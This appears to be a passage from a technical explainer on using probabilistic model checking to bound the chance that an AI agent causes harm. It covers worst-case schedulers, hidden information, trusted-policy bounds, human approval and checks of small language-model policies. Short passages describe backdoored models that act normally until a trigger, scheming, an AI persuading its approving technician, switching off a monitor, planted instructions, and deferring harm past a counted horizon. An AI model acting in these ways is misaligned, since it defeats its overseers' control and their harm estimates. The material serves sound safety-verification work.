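An ordinary scheduler sees the whole state, including the code, so it can enter the right code and the bound over all schedulers is 1. If the agent can't see the code and learns only that a guess was wrong, its plan is a list of three guesses, which can include at most three of the 1,024 codes. Choosing between lists at random doesn't help, because it only averages their chances of success.

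An agent without memory can't keep track of which guesses it has tried. If it is also deterministic, it makes the same guess three times. If it can randomize, it can guess at random each time and succeed with probability 1 − (1023/1024)³, which is only about three in a million below the 3/1024 it would get from three different guesses. Random choices can therefore give an agent that can't see the state most of the benefit of memory.

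To use the smaller bound of 3/1024, the operator has to show that the code isn't in a configuration file, a log or an old chat message. If the error message shows whether a guess was too high or too low, the agent can adapt its second and third guesses, so its plan can cover 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 codes instead of three. If the probability that the agent learns anything beyond what the operator assumed is at most q, the operator can account for this by adding q to the bound.

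### Partially observable MDPs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes agents with limited information. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an MDP with a set of observations and a function o that gives the observation in each state. A policy may use all observations and actions so far, but not the states behind them. Dalrymple and colleagues define an AI policy the same way. In the code example, o returns "wrong" after every failed guess, whatever the code is.

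Pmax(k) remains a valid upper bound for observation-based policies, but how loose it is varies a lot. For the code, the bound is 1 when 3/1024 would be enough. In an example by Asadi and colleagues, an agent can *wait* or *commit*. Committing succeeds if a hidden change has already happened and otherwise fails permanently. If each wait triggers the change with probability 0.5, an agent that sees nothing can wait k − 1 times and then commit, which succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^(k−1). An agent that sees the change can do no better within k steps, so hiding the state provides no safety here.

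Computing the maximum over observation-based policies is much harder than computing Pmax(k). The table shows how hard it is to decide whether some policy reaches a given value, for horizons no longer than the size of the model.

| What the policy can use | Finite horizon | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| the whole state | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| all observations so far | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
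| only the current observation | NP-complete | ETR-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the PSPACE result in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Asadi and colleagues report that even approximating the probability is undecidable. ETR-complete problems are as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The ETR result holds for any fixed amount of memory and allows policies to toss coins. The NP-complete entry is for deterministic policies.

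*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) gives a proof of the NP-complete entry that shows where the difficulty comes from. The proof uses 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which the player sets variables to true or false to satisfy a list of clauses. Each clause gives a value for each of three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has that value. The POMDP goes through the clauses and shows the agent one variable at a time, without showing which clause it belongs to. The agent reaches the target state if its answers satisfy every clause. A memoryless deterministic agent must give the same answer each time it sees the same variable, so it reaches the target with probability 1 if its answers solve the puzzle and 0 otherwise. Telling a maximum of 1 from a maximum of 0 is therefore as hard as deciding whether the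 puzzle has a solution. A scheduler that sees the whole state can give the same variable different values in different clauses, so it can always reach the target, and the all-scheduler bound is 1 whether or not the puzzle has a solution.

For policies that remember all observations, Lusena and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can get within a constant factor of the highest total reward unless P = PSPACE, which hardly anyone expects. The theorem covers non-negative rewards in general, and the probability of reaching a target is a special case that can be easier. Lusena and colleagues also cite a result by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko that if no more than a fixed number of states share an observation, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best policy to within any fixed additive error. This helps little in the code example, where 1,024 states look the same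 to the agent and the number doubles with each extra bit.

The problem stays hard even when the only unknown is a fact that never changes, like the code. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) studies an agent that faces one of several known environments without being told which, and must reach its target with a given probability in each. Deciding whether it can is NP-hard even if no run ever returns to an earlier state.

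A safety claim only needs an upper bound, and there are several ways to get a better one than Pmax(k). One is to replace the hidden state by what the agent could know about it. For the code, it's enough to record how many different codes the agent has tried. After n wrong guesses, a new guess succeeds with probability 1/(1024 − n). The result is an ordinary MDP with a handful of states, and backward induction gives

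1/1024 + (1023/1024) · (1/1023) + (1022/1024) · (1/1022) = 3/1024.

This works because all untried codes are equally likely. In general, the new state must be the agent's *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given everything it has observed. According to *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025), the function that maps each belief to its best value grows exponentially in complexity with the horizon.

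Another method starts from the all-scheduler bound and improves it where it is unrealistic. *Verification of Partial-Information Probabilistic Systems Using Counterexample-Guided Refinements* (Giro and Rabe, 2012) uses an ordinary model checker to find the worst scheduler with full information, and then checks whether that scheduler acts on information the real system couldn't have. If it does, the method uses that information to refine the analysis. Every bound it produces is safe, so an engineer can stop as soon as one is low enough. The method can't succeed on every system, because the general problem is undecidable.

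Hidden information also matters when several AIs work on separate machines. Suppose one copy sees a coin toss, a second copy must name the result to cause harm, and the two can't communicate. A single scheduler that controls both succeeds with probability 1, but the real copies succeed with probability 0.5. Giro and D'Argenio, in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, point out that ordinary model checking overestimates the extreme probabilities for loosely connected systems like this. The restricted problem, in which each copy acts only on what it can observe, is "neither decidable nor approximable", as their subtitle puts it. The bound from treating all copies as one scheduler is computable, and it still holds if the copies find a way to communicate.

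### Fairness

Engineers who verify distributed programs often assume fairness. In an MDP, a scheduler is fair if it takes every action available in a state infinitely often whenever the process visits that state infinitely often. Ordinary fairness requires this with probability 1, and strict fairness requires it on every path. For an AI, the assumption might be that an agent that keeps running will eventually report to a person.

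Over a finite horizon, requiring schedulers to be fair doesn't change the maximum or minimum probability of harm. Baier and Kwiatkowska proved that backward induction gives the right maximum and minimum whether one considers all schedulers, only fair ones or only strictly fair ones. Jansen reprints the page of their paper that contains the proof. For any scheduler σ, another scheduler can copy σ for the first k steps and then cycle forever through the available actions in each state. This second scheduler is strictly fair and has the same probability of harm within k steps as σ. The argument covers any event that depends only on the first k steps.

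Without a time limit, fairness can matter. If the example server again has the action *wait*, which changes nothing, the lowest probability of ever causing harm is 0, because an agent can wait forever. A fair agent must eventually stop waiting and end up in Harm or Done. Only *quick* leads to Done, and it fails with probability 0.4, so the lowest probability for fair schedulers is 0.4. With a limit of k steps, a fair agent can still wait for all k of them, so Pmin(k) is 0 for every k.

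An assumption with a deadline can lower Pmax(k). *Bounded Fairness for Probabilistic Distributed Algorithms* adapts such assumptions to MDPs, for algorithms that run on nearly identical devices, such as the nodes of a sensor network. Suppose the server has an action *report* that hands the job to a person and leads to Done. Suppose also that the agent has to take this action within two steps if the server is still in Normal. The agent can then no longer follow *stage* with *quick*, so the highest probability of harm within two steps falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Sensor nodes might meet a deadline because they run at about the same speed. With an unexamined AI, the operator would need a timer that takes over at the deadline.

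### Closeness to a trusted policy

Developers often build a new AI by modifying one that they know well, so it's tempting to consider only schedulers that behave much like the old one. Let β be the trusted policy, and suppose that after every path ρ, the AI policy σ takes no action more than c times as often as β would:

σ(ρ)(a) ≤ c · β(ρ)(a) for every action a.

The probability of a path with k steps is a product of k choice probabilities and k transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, and each choice probability is at most c times as high under σ, so the path is at most c^k times as likely. Adding up all paths that reach harm gives

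Pr^σ(harm within k) ≤ c^k · Pr^β(harm within k).

| c | c^10 | c^50 | c^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.64 | 2.70 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 117 | 13,781 |
| 2 | 1,024 | about 10^15 | about 10^30 |

With c = 1.1 and 50 steps, a bound of 0.001 on the AI's harm would require the trusted policy to cause harm less than once in 117,000 runs. The requirement is stricter for language models, because they choose actions token by token. If each token is at most 1.1 times as likely as under the trusted policy and an action takes 20 tokens, then c for the action can be as high as 1.1^20, or about 6.7.

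The factor c^k can't be lowered without using details of the MDP. If harm requires k specific choices in a row, and the trusted policy makes each with probability 0.5 and the AI with 0.55, the AI is exactly 1.1^k times as likely to cause harm. For a particular MDP, the true maximum can be far lower than the c^k bound. If β depends only on the state, backward induction can compute this maximum with a small change, much as it does for interval MDPs. In each round, the program gives the most harmful action c times its probability under β, then does the same for the next most harmful, until the probabilities add up to one.

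Suppose the trusted policy on the server takes *idle* with probability 0.98 and *quick* and *stage* with 0.01 each, and c is 1.1.

| k | Trusted policy | Highest within the class | c^k times the trusted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.426 |
| 50 | 0.541 | 0.567 | 63 |

The trusted policy rarely takes the two dangerous actions, so making them 10% more likely barely matters, and the simple formula vastly overestimates the difference.

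Knowing c is harder, because the inequality has to hold after every path, including untested ones. A model with a backdoor can match the trusted policy β until the trigger appears and then take an action that β never takes, in which case no finite c is large enough. A developer who can read both models' action probabilities could enforce the limit in software by capping the AI's probabilities before an action is drawn. The software could also limit the product of the ratios over a whole run to some number C, switching to β once the product reaches C. The AI's probability of harm is then at most C times that of β, however many steps there are.

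### When an exclusion keeps the bound sound

A bound computed over a smaller class of schedulers holds for the AI if some scheduler in the class is at least as likely as the AI to cause harm within k steps. There are two ways to show that the class contains such a scheduler.

One way to justify excluding schedulers is to show that each has an equally or more harmful counterpart that remains. This justifies leaving out unfair schedulers, and also schedulers that toss coins or remember more than the number of steps left, as long as the state records whether harm has occurred. Bertrand and colleagues prove that coin tosses are unnecessary even in MDPs with infinitely many states, provided that each state has finitely many actions. Arguments of this kind require no facts about the AI, but they don't lower the bound.

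To lower the bound, the operator has to show that the AI's policy belongs to the smaller class. This requires a constraint outside the AI, such as a permission system that keeps the AI from reading the code, or a program that wipes its memory and caps its action probabilities. Passing tests isn't enough, and neither is a developer's opinion that the AI would never behave in a certain way.

Restrictions on schedulers that are sound separately may be unsound together. Suppose the 10-bit code appears on the agent's screen once, before the guessing starts, and the screen then shows only a prompt. Considering only observation-based schedulers is sound, since the agent sees only the screen. Considering only step-counting schedulers is also sound if their choices can depend on the whole state. Under both restrictions, a scheduler's choices can depend only on the current screen and the number of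 steps left. The code is no longer on the screen when guessing starts, so the maximum probability of harm is 3/1024, but an agent that remembers the code can cause harm with probability 1.

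## When is the bound true but too high to be useful?

An agent that always idles on the example server causes harm within two steps with probability 0.0199. The bound, Pmax(2), is 0.7, about 35 times as high. The bound is correct for this agent, but an operator who tolerates a probability of 0.05 and looks only at the bound would reject the agent.

The *looseness* of the bound is the gap between Pmax(k) and the harm probability of the AI policy in use:

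looseness = Pmax(k) − Pr^σ(harm within k), where σ is the AI policy.

An operator who hasn't examined an AI can't compute how loose the bound is for it, Pmax(k) − Pr^σ, because Pr^σ is unknown. But Pr^σ is never below Pmin(k), so the looseness is at most Pmax(k) − Pmin(k), which a model checker can compute from the MDP alone. If that difference is small, the bound is nearly exact for every AI.

| k | Pmin(k) | Always *idle* | Pmax(k) | Looseness for always *idle* |
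|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.7 | 0.680 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.9988 | 0.903 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.634 | 1.000 | 0.366 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.007 |

The bound is loosest at six steps, then tightens because the idle agent's own risk rises toward it. At 500 steps, the bound is almost exact for this agent.

A large gap can also reflect real differences between AIs. Any bound that covers all of Baheri and Wei's controllers must be at least about 0.85, so it will be very loose for the one that never caused harm.

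*Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes* (Piribauer, 2024) defines a more general measure of how much the open choices matter. It considers two independent runs of the MDP, each with its own scheduler, and chooses the schedulers to maximize the expected squared difference between the outcomes. Half of that maximum is the demonic variance. The non-determinism score is the fraction by which the demonic variance exceeds the largest variance a single scheduler can produce, and it lies between 0 and 1. If harm counts as 1 and safety as 0, the server scores 0.39 at k = 2. At k = 1 it scores 0, even though the spread is 0.4. The score is 0 whenever Pmax(k) is at most one half, because no pair of schedulers then gives a larger expected squared difference than two runs of the most harmful scheduler. Most safety thresholds are far below one half, so the spread is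 more informative here.

### A scheduler that looks for harm

The bound is loose mainly because backward induction picks the most harmful action in every state at every step. A real agent might pick that action occasionally or never.

This matters more as the horizon grows. Suppose that in every state outside harm, the agent has some action that causes harm immediately with probability at least p. A scheduler that always takes such an action stays safe for k steps with probability at most (1 − p)^k, so

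Pmax(k) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.001, Pmax(1000) is at least 0.63. If an agent takes an action with that risk on only one step in a hundred and does nothing dangerous otherwise, its probability of harm over those 1,000 steps is about 0.01.

Conversely, if no action in any state outside harm causes immediate harm with probability above p, then Pmax(k) is at most 1 − (1 − p)^k. To keep Pmax(1000) below 0.01 this way, an operator would need p to be about 0.00001. Showing with 95% confidence that one action meets that limit in one state takes about 300,000 trials without harm.

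The growth stops if the agent can't keep repeating the risky action. On the server, *quick* ends the episode whether or not it causes harm, so the probability that *quick* alone causes harm never exceeds 0.4, however long the horizon.

The bound can be far looser when harm requires a long sequence of specific choices. Suppose harm requires ten particular choices in a row, with three actions available each time. The worst scheduler makes all ten, so Pmax(10) is 1, but an agent that chooses uniformly at random makes them in one run out of 59,049 on average.

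### When people's choices are open too

If the engineer also leaves human behavior unspecified, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, a single scheduler in an ordinary MDP chooses both the AI's actions and the people's, and coordinates them perfectly.

Suppose a technician has to approve every *quick* and every *stage*, and after a refusal the server idles for that step.

| What the technician does | Highest probability of harm within two steps |
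|---|---|
| anything at all | 0.7 |
| approves one request in ten, at random | 0.105 |
| whatever makes harm least likely | 0.0199 |

In the first row, approval has no effect on the bound, because the scheduler has the technician approve whatever does the most damage.

The last row treats the technician as an opponent of the AI. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes turn-based stochastic games, which are like MDPs except that each state belongs to one of several players. In its example, a human operator decides whether a robot goes east or west, and the robot decides how fast. Backward induction still works on such a game with a time limit, taking the maximum in the AI's states and the minimum in the technician's.

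A technician who knows the model and judges every request correctly can hold any AI to 0.0199. Real technicians get tired and approve bad requests, so this isn't a bound on what will happen. The middle row is a better forecast if there are data on how often they do this. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* reports a similar analysis for a drone under partial human control, in which the trade-off between mission time and the risk of straying into restricted zones depends on the operator's accuracy.

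People and AIs often have different aims without being opponents. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (2023) covers this case with equilibria, which are sets of strategies for players with "differing, but not strictly opposing objectives". To compute an equilibrium, the engineer has to specify each player's objective, and nobody knows the objective of an unexamined AI.

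A more practical approach is to use two thresholds. In *Expectations or Guarantees?*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014) look for controllers that guarantee a minimum result against a hostile environment and a better average result against a realistic one. An operator could require one limit on harm for any technician, and a stricter limit for a technician who behaves as expected from the data.

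But the coordinated scheduler is sometimes plausible. If the AI writes the requests that the technician reads, it can influence the technician's answers, and a persuasive AI could bring the real risk close to the value in the first row.

### Harm that would happen anyway

Pmax(k) covers all harm in the model, including harm the AI does not cause. For example, the unpatched server fails with probability 0.01 per step even if nobody installs an agent.

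Pmin(k) is the part of the probability of harm that no AI can avoid. On the server, it passes 0.1 at k = 12, so no AI can keep the probability of harm over 12 steps to 0.1 or less.

Pmin(k) differs from the background hazard because a good agent can do better than one that does nothing. Over 100 steps, idling leads to harm with probability 0.634, and the best scheduler lowers this to 0.4 by patching the server immediately.

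To separate the AI's contribution from the background, the operator can subtract a do-nothing baseline. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that ARIA published for its research programme in May 2026, names this kind of specification: an upper bound on the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". If b(k) is the probability of harm within k steps when the AI does nothing, then the largest excess that any scheduler can cause is

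Pmax(k) − b(k).

No new algorithm is needed, because b(k) is the same for every scheduler. If doing nothing means idling, the largest excess is 0.680 at k = 2 and 0.366 at k = 100.

Subtracting probabilities gives about the same difference for a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 as for a rise from 0.50 to 0.51, but the first multiplies the odds of harm by about 101 and the second by only 1.04. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that withholds an output if the predicted log-odds of harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a set amount. A bound over all schedulers can use log-odds too, since the scheduler with the highest probability of harm also has the highest log-odds.

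#### What "doing nothing" means

The baseline could be a world where the AI is present but idle, or a world without the AI. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the second, and adds a set of transition probabilities to the MDP for the case in which nobody deploys the agent.

The excess can differ a lot depending on whether the baseline is no AI or an idle AI. Suppose that without an AI, a technician would install the update by hand on the first step, with a 0.05 chance of wrecking the server. Then b(100) is 0.05. An AI that takes over the job and idles causes harm with probability 0.634, so its excess is 0.584. Measured against an idle AI, its excess would be zero.

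If people's choices are left open both with and without the AI, b(k) is no longer a single number, and the largest possible excess is Pmax(k) with the AI minus Pmin(k) without it. This bound is safe but pessimistic, because it compares the worst human behavior with the AI to the best human behavior without it. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms for many such comparisons between reachability probabilities, under one scheduler or several, that often run in polynomial time. For example, to compare two targets, it assigns a reward of 1 for reaching the first and −1 for reaching the second, then optimizes the expected total.

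Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an AI driving on a highway, where inaction probably ends in a crash. This would put b(k) close to 1, so almost any driving would pass a test of excess harm. Lindner et al. suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline, but designing one takes time and isn't always feasible.

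#### A negative excess can hide harm

On the server, an agent that takes *quick* right away causes harm with probability 0.4. Idling for 100 steps leads to harm with probability 0.634, so the agent's excess over idling is 0.4 − 0.634 = −0.234. The agent therefore helps on average, but it may still wreck some servers that would have survived without it.

Dalrymple and colleagues define harm in a way that identifies these cases. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise defines a causal harm gap relative to a baseline decision and derives lower and upper bounds on it.

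Bounds are often the best one can do, because an MDP doesn't specify how the two futures of the same server are related. If they are independent, the agent wrecks a server that would have survived with probability 0.4 × 0.366 ≈ 0.146. This probability is 0 if every server that *quick* wrecks would have failed anyway, and 0.366 if all of them would have survived. An operator who is responsible for each customer separately might care about this probability more than the average, and would need a more detailed model to calculate it.

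### Harm postponed past the horizon

At k = 1, the scheduler with the lowest probability of harm takes *stage*, which only delays the harm until after the one step that is counted.

The problem remains at k = 2. The minimizing scheduler idles and then stages, which gives a probability of harm of 0.01 within two steps and 0.505 within three. Always idling gives 0.0199 and 0.0297. Anyone who deployed the minimizing scheduler as "the safest policy" would get an agent that tends to stage just before the step limit, because the resulting harm would come too late to be counted.

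A do-nothing baseline can make this look even better. Over one step, *stage* has an excess of −0.01 compared with *idle*, so it appears to be an improvement.

Researchers who penalize AI agents for side effects have faced the same difficulty. Some of their methods compare each action with doing nothing at that step, then simulate further inaction to catch delayed effects. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that the simulation must run long enough for those effects to appear. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) shows that the step-by-step comparison can fail even with such simulations. In its example, an agent opens the door to leave the house, and wind will later knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the whole penalty when it opens the door, so it has no reason to close the door afterward. The paper recommends running the baseline from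 the start of the episode instead, as b(k) does.

That still doesn't account for harm after step k. The simplest fix is to change the starting values of backward induction. For each state s outside harm, the engineer replaces V_0(s) = 0 with the probability that harm later follows from s, given what happens after the agent stops. If people safely take over a server in Normal but nobody can close the hole in a server in Exposed, then V_0(Normal) = 0 and V_0(Exposed) = 1.

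| | Harm within k only | Counting open holes at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pmin(1) | 0 | 0.01 |
| Pmin(2) | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| Pmax(1) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Pmax(2) | 0.7 | 0.75 |

The minimizing scheduler now idles on both steps. The maximum rises too, because an agent can also deliberately leave damage behind. If nobody can estimate what happens after the agent stops, it is safe to set V_0 to 1 in every state that might lead to harm later, though this makes the bound looser.

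### Reading the worst scheduler

When Pmax(k) is above the threshold, the engineer can't tell from the number alone whether the model is too pessimistic or the setting is dangerous. They can usually find out by extracting the scheduler that attains Pmax(k) from the model checker and considering whether the AI could really behave that way.

In the server example, the scheduler for k = 2 is easy to read because it is just "*stage*, then *quick*". A realistic model may have millions of states, and a list with an action for each one is unreadable. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) shorten the list in three stages in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*. First, they accept a scheduler slightly below the maximum, because a simple scheduler that is one percent less harmful is more useful for debugging than a very large optimal one. Next,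 they rank states by how likely the scheduler is to pass through them on its way to the error, and give little weight to the unlikely ones. Finally, they fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the model's variables. The trees had only a few dozen nodes, even for some systems too large to fit in memory.

For the server with a clock, the exact tree has one test. It takes *stage* if more than one step is left and *quick* otherwise. At k = 10 the test is unnecessary, because always taking *stage* comes within 0.001 of the maximum.

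The engineer can check a readable scheduler for steps that couldn't happen. The scheduler may use facts the AI can't see, such as the random code in the password example, or it may depend on a technician approving something absurd. It may also exploit chance in a way reality doesn't allow.

The server may be a case of the last kind. At k = 10 the worst scheduler stages repeatedly, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of opening a hole. Suppose the engineer finds that the result actually depends on a configuration setting that never changes, so if *stage* doesn't open a hole the first time, it never will. The engineer then adds a state for "staged once without a hole", in which staging again does nothing, and reruns the computation.

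| k | Pmax(k), original model | Pmax(k), repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.703 |
| 10 | 0.9988 | 0.723 |

The repaired model assumes the AI can't find out the setting before it stages. If it can, the maximum at k = 10 is 0.726, so the assumption hardly matters in this case.

Verification researchers have automated similar loops. In *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008), the checker works on a simplified model, and the method adds detail when the full system can't reproduce a counterexample. An engineer who repairs a model by hand has no full system to check against, only evidence about the world, and may be tempted to keep repairing until the bound is low enough. Each change should therefore rest on a fact that somebody else can check, like the configuration setting, and never on a feeling that the AI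 wouldn't do what the counterexample shows.

Every repair also requires a new computation, because the next-worst scheduler may be nearly as bad. If the server turned out to have no *stage* command, Pmax(2) would fall only from 0.7 to 0.406, which an agent reaches by idling and then taking *quick*.

If the AI could follow the remaining scheduler, the high bound reflects a real risk. The operator can then measure how the actual AI behaves, block some of its actions, or decide not to deploy it.

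### Would an AI really look for harm?

Many people's first objection to the bound is that Pmax(k) measures the wrong danger because it assumes a malicious agent. Marklund and colleagues make a version of this argument about worst-case values in general. A worst-case value describes an agent that is malicious and knows exactly how to do damage, but the main worry in the alignment literature is an agent that causes a catastrophe as a byproduct of pursuing some other goal. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, where the animals suffer terribly but less than they would if people set out to torture them.

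There is also evidence that AI errors are often too erratic to amount to a plan. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into bias, which repeats from run to run as it would if the model consistently pursued a wrong goal, and variance, which changes between runs. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, the share of error due to variance grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but their errors on the hardest tasks were just as erratic or more so. Hägele and colleagues expect some future AI failures to look like industrial accidents.

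When a harm requires a long plan, the bound can be far too high for an agent that makes random mistakes, because such an agent will almost never make, say, ten particular choices in a row.

This evidence is limited, however. The frontier models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and today's agents carry out much longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger reasoning budgets and combining several answers both made errors more consistent, and developers have good reason to do both. An agent that is erratic on average can still follow a harmful plan in rare runs.

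Assuming a harm-seeking scheduler can be realistic even if the AI isn't malicious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how an AI can learn a goal that its developers didn't intend. One agent, trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place, went to that place even after researchers had moved the coin. The report warns that more capable systems could pursue such goals more effectively and deceive the people overseeing them. If the unintended goal is easier to reach with the monitor switched off, and the MDP labels that state as harm, a competent agent will behave much like the harm-seeking scheduler.

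Sometimes an agent doesn't need an unusual goal to reach the bound, either. An agent that wants to finish the update quickly takes *quick*, and at k = 1 its probability of causing harm is exactly Pmax(1). The bound is tight whenever the most harmful action is also the most convenient one. If an outsider can plant instructions in the files that an agent reads, that person may be seeking harm even if the agent isn't.

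Pmax(k) is a maximum over all schedulers, so it bounds the probability of harm without assuming that the AI won't seek it. Nobody yet has a dependable way to establish that assumption for an AI that can plan over the whole horizon, which makes Pmax(k) a reasonable basis for a guarantee. It is a poor forecast of an agent's accident rate, though, because the agent may not seek harm.

Safety cases have started to treat scheming and mistakes separately. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a case for a company called RobotCorp, in which harm without human malice must have a probability below 1 in 20,000. This allowance is split equally between scheming by the AI and mistakes, so the limit for each is 1 in 40,000, and mistakes have a separate safety case. If Pmax(k) were below 1 in 40,000, it would meet both limits for the harms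 in the model. If it is higher, evidence about how the AI behaves can still be used to show that the limit on mistakes is met. Showing the same for scheming requires either a reason to believe that the AI won't follow the worst scheduler or a setting in which it can't.

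## What does checking the AI's actual policy give instead?

An engineer who can query the AI can compute the probability of harm under that AI's policy instead of the maximum over all schedulers. This policy-specific check fixes every choice as the AI would make it, which turns the MDP into an induced Markov chain. A model checker then computes the probability of harm in that chain, and the result holds only for that AI. For an agent that always idles on the example server, the probability over two steps is 0.0199, compared with the bound of 0.7.

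### Building the chain state by state

If the AI's choice depends only on the current state, the chain needs no more states than the MDP, and usually far fewer. The program starts at the initial state, queries the AI for its action there, and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear.

With the dictionary `mdp` from the certificate checker, this takes a few lines of Python.

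```python
def induced_chain(policy, start="Normal"):
    chain, todo = {}, [start]
    while todo:
        s = todo.pop()
        if s not in chain:
            actions = mdp[s]
            a = policy(s) if len(actions) > 1 else next(iter(actions))
            chain[s] = actions[a]
            todo.extend(chain[s])
    return chain

def harm(chain, k, start="Normal"):
    v = {s: int(s == "Harm") for s in chain}
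    for _ in range(k):
        v = {s: sum(q * v[t] for t, q in chain[s].items()) for s in chain}
    return v[start]
```

The second function is backward induction without the maximum, since each state now has only one action. For the idle agent, the first function makes one query and returns a chain with two states, Normal and Harm. The chain leaves out Exposed and Done because an idling agent can't reach them.

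*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) applies the same construction to policies that sample each action from a probability distribution. The chain then has to include the next states for every action the policy might take, weighted by that action's probability, so the engineer needs the AI's action probabilities and not just one sampled action.

### Language models on a frozen lake

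*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) runs this check on five language models using COOL-MC, a tool that builds a policy's induced chain and passes it to Storm. For each state it reaches, the program writes a prompt describing it, and a parser turns the model's reply into an action. If the parser finds no valid action, the program can use a default action. Fixed random seeds ensure that the same prompt always gets the same reply.

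The models were small enough to run on the same machine as the model checker, and they had three tasks. In the first, the agent has to reach a goal on a frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid, without falling into any of four holes. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. In the second, a taxi has to reach a gas station before its fuel runs out. In the third, a trader has to avoid losing all its money and stocks. For comparison, Gross and colleagues also checked networks trained on each task by reinforcement learning.

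| Policy | Ever falls in the water | Ever runs out of fuel | Ever goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 0 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

All these queries are unbounded, meaning they compute the probability that the harm ever happens, with no limit on the number of steps. Each number is therefore also an upper bound, possibly a loose one, on the probability of harm within k steps under the same policy, for any k. An engineer could get the exact value for k steps by changing only the query, because the chain stays the same.

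Any policy's probability of harm lies between the minimum and the maximum over all policies, so the frozen-lake results show that the maximum is at least 0.98 and the minimum is 0. The maximum is exactly 1. The agent can enter the goal only from the cell to its left. If it always chooses "left" there, it never enters the goal, because the ice can push it only up or down. If it also heads for the holes everywhere else, it is certain to fall in eventually. Without a time limit, the bound over all policies is therefore useless on this lake, but checking the trained network's policy shows that the network falls in with probability 0.18.

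Mistral's result of 0, which looks like the safest in the column, comes from an agent that never leaves the top row. Its chain had only four states and ten transitions, and on this grid only choosing "up" every time fits those numbers. The agent starts in the top row, where the border blocks upward moves and the ice can only carry it sideways, so it slides back and forth forever without falling in or reaching the goal.

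A later paper by the first author reports that no policy reaches the goal on this lake with probability above 0.822. An agent that does its best to get there therefore falls in about 18% of the time, as the trained network does. An agent can reduce that risk to 0 by not attempting the task, so an operator should look at the probability of reaching the goal as well as the probability of falling in. Storm can compute the chance of reaching the goal from the same chain, with no further queries to the AI.

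These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and their results do not describe current systems. Even among small and mid-size models the differences are large. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, asked three open-weights models questions about seven MDPs, including a frozen lake, and graded the answers against a model checker. The questions included which action is best in a given state and which of two states is safer. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-size model 70%, while a model with a billion parameters did worse than random guessing. (A model that names the best action in a single state may still act badly over a whole run, as Gross and Spieker point out.)

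### Letting a language model write the policy

The later paper *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses much larger language models in a different role. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro read a task's PRISM code and write out, as plain numbers, all the weights of a small neural network, which chooses the actions in their place. COOL-MC and Storm then check the network. If it fails the requirement, the language model receives the computed probability and a sample of the network's decisions, and edits the weights.

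It may seem surprising that anyone can write a neural network by hand, but for these tasks the building blocks are simple. The state consists of whole numbers, and with relu(z) = max(0, z), the expression

relu(x − c + 1) − relu(x − c)

is 1 if x is at least c and 0 otherwise. Two neurons can therefore test whether a taxi has at least 4 units of fuel, and another neuron can combine several such tests into a rule.

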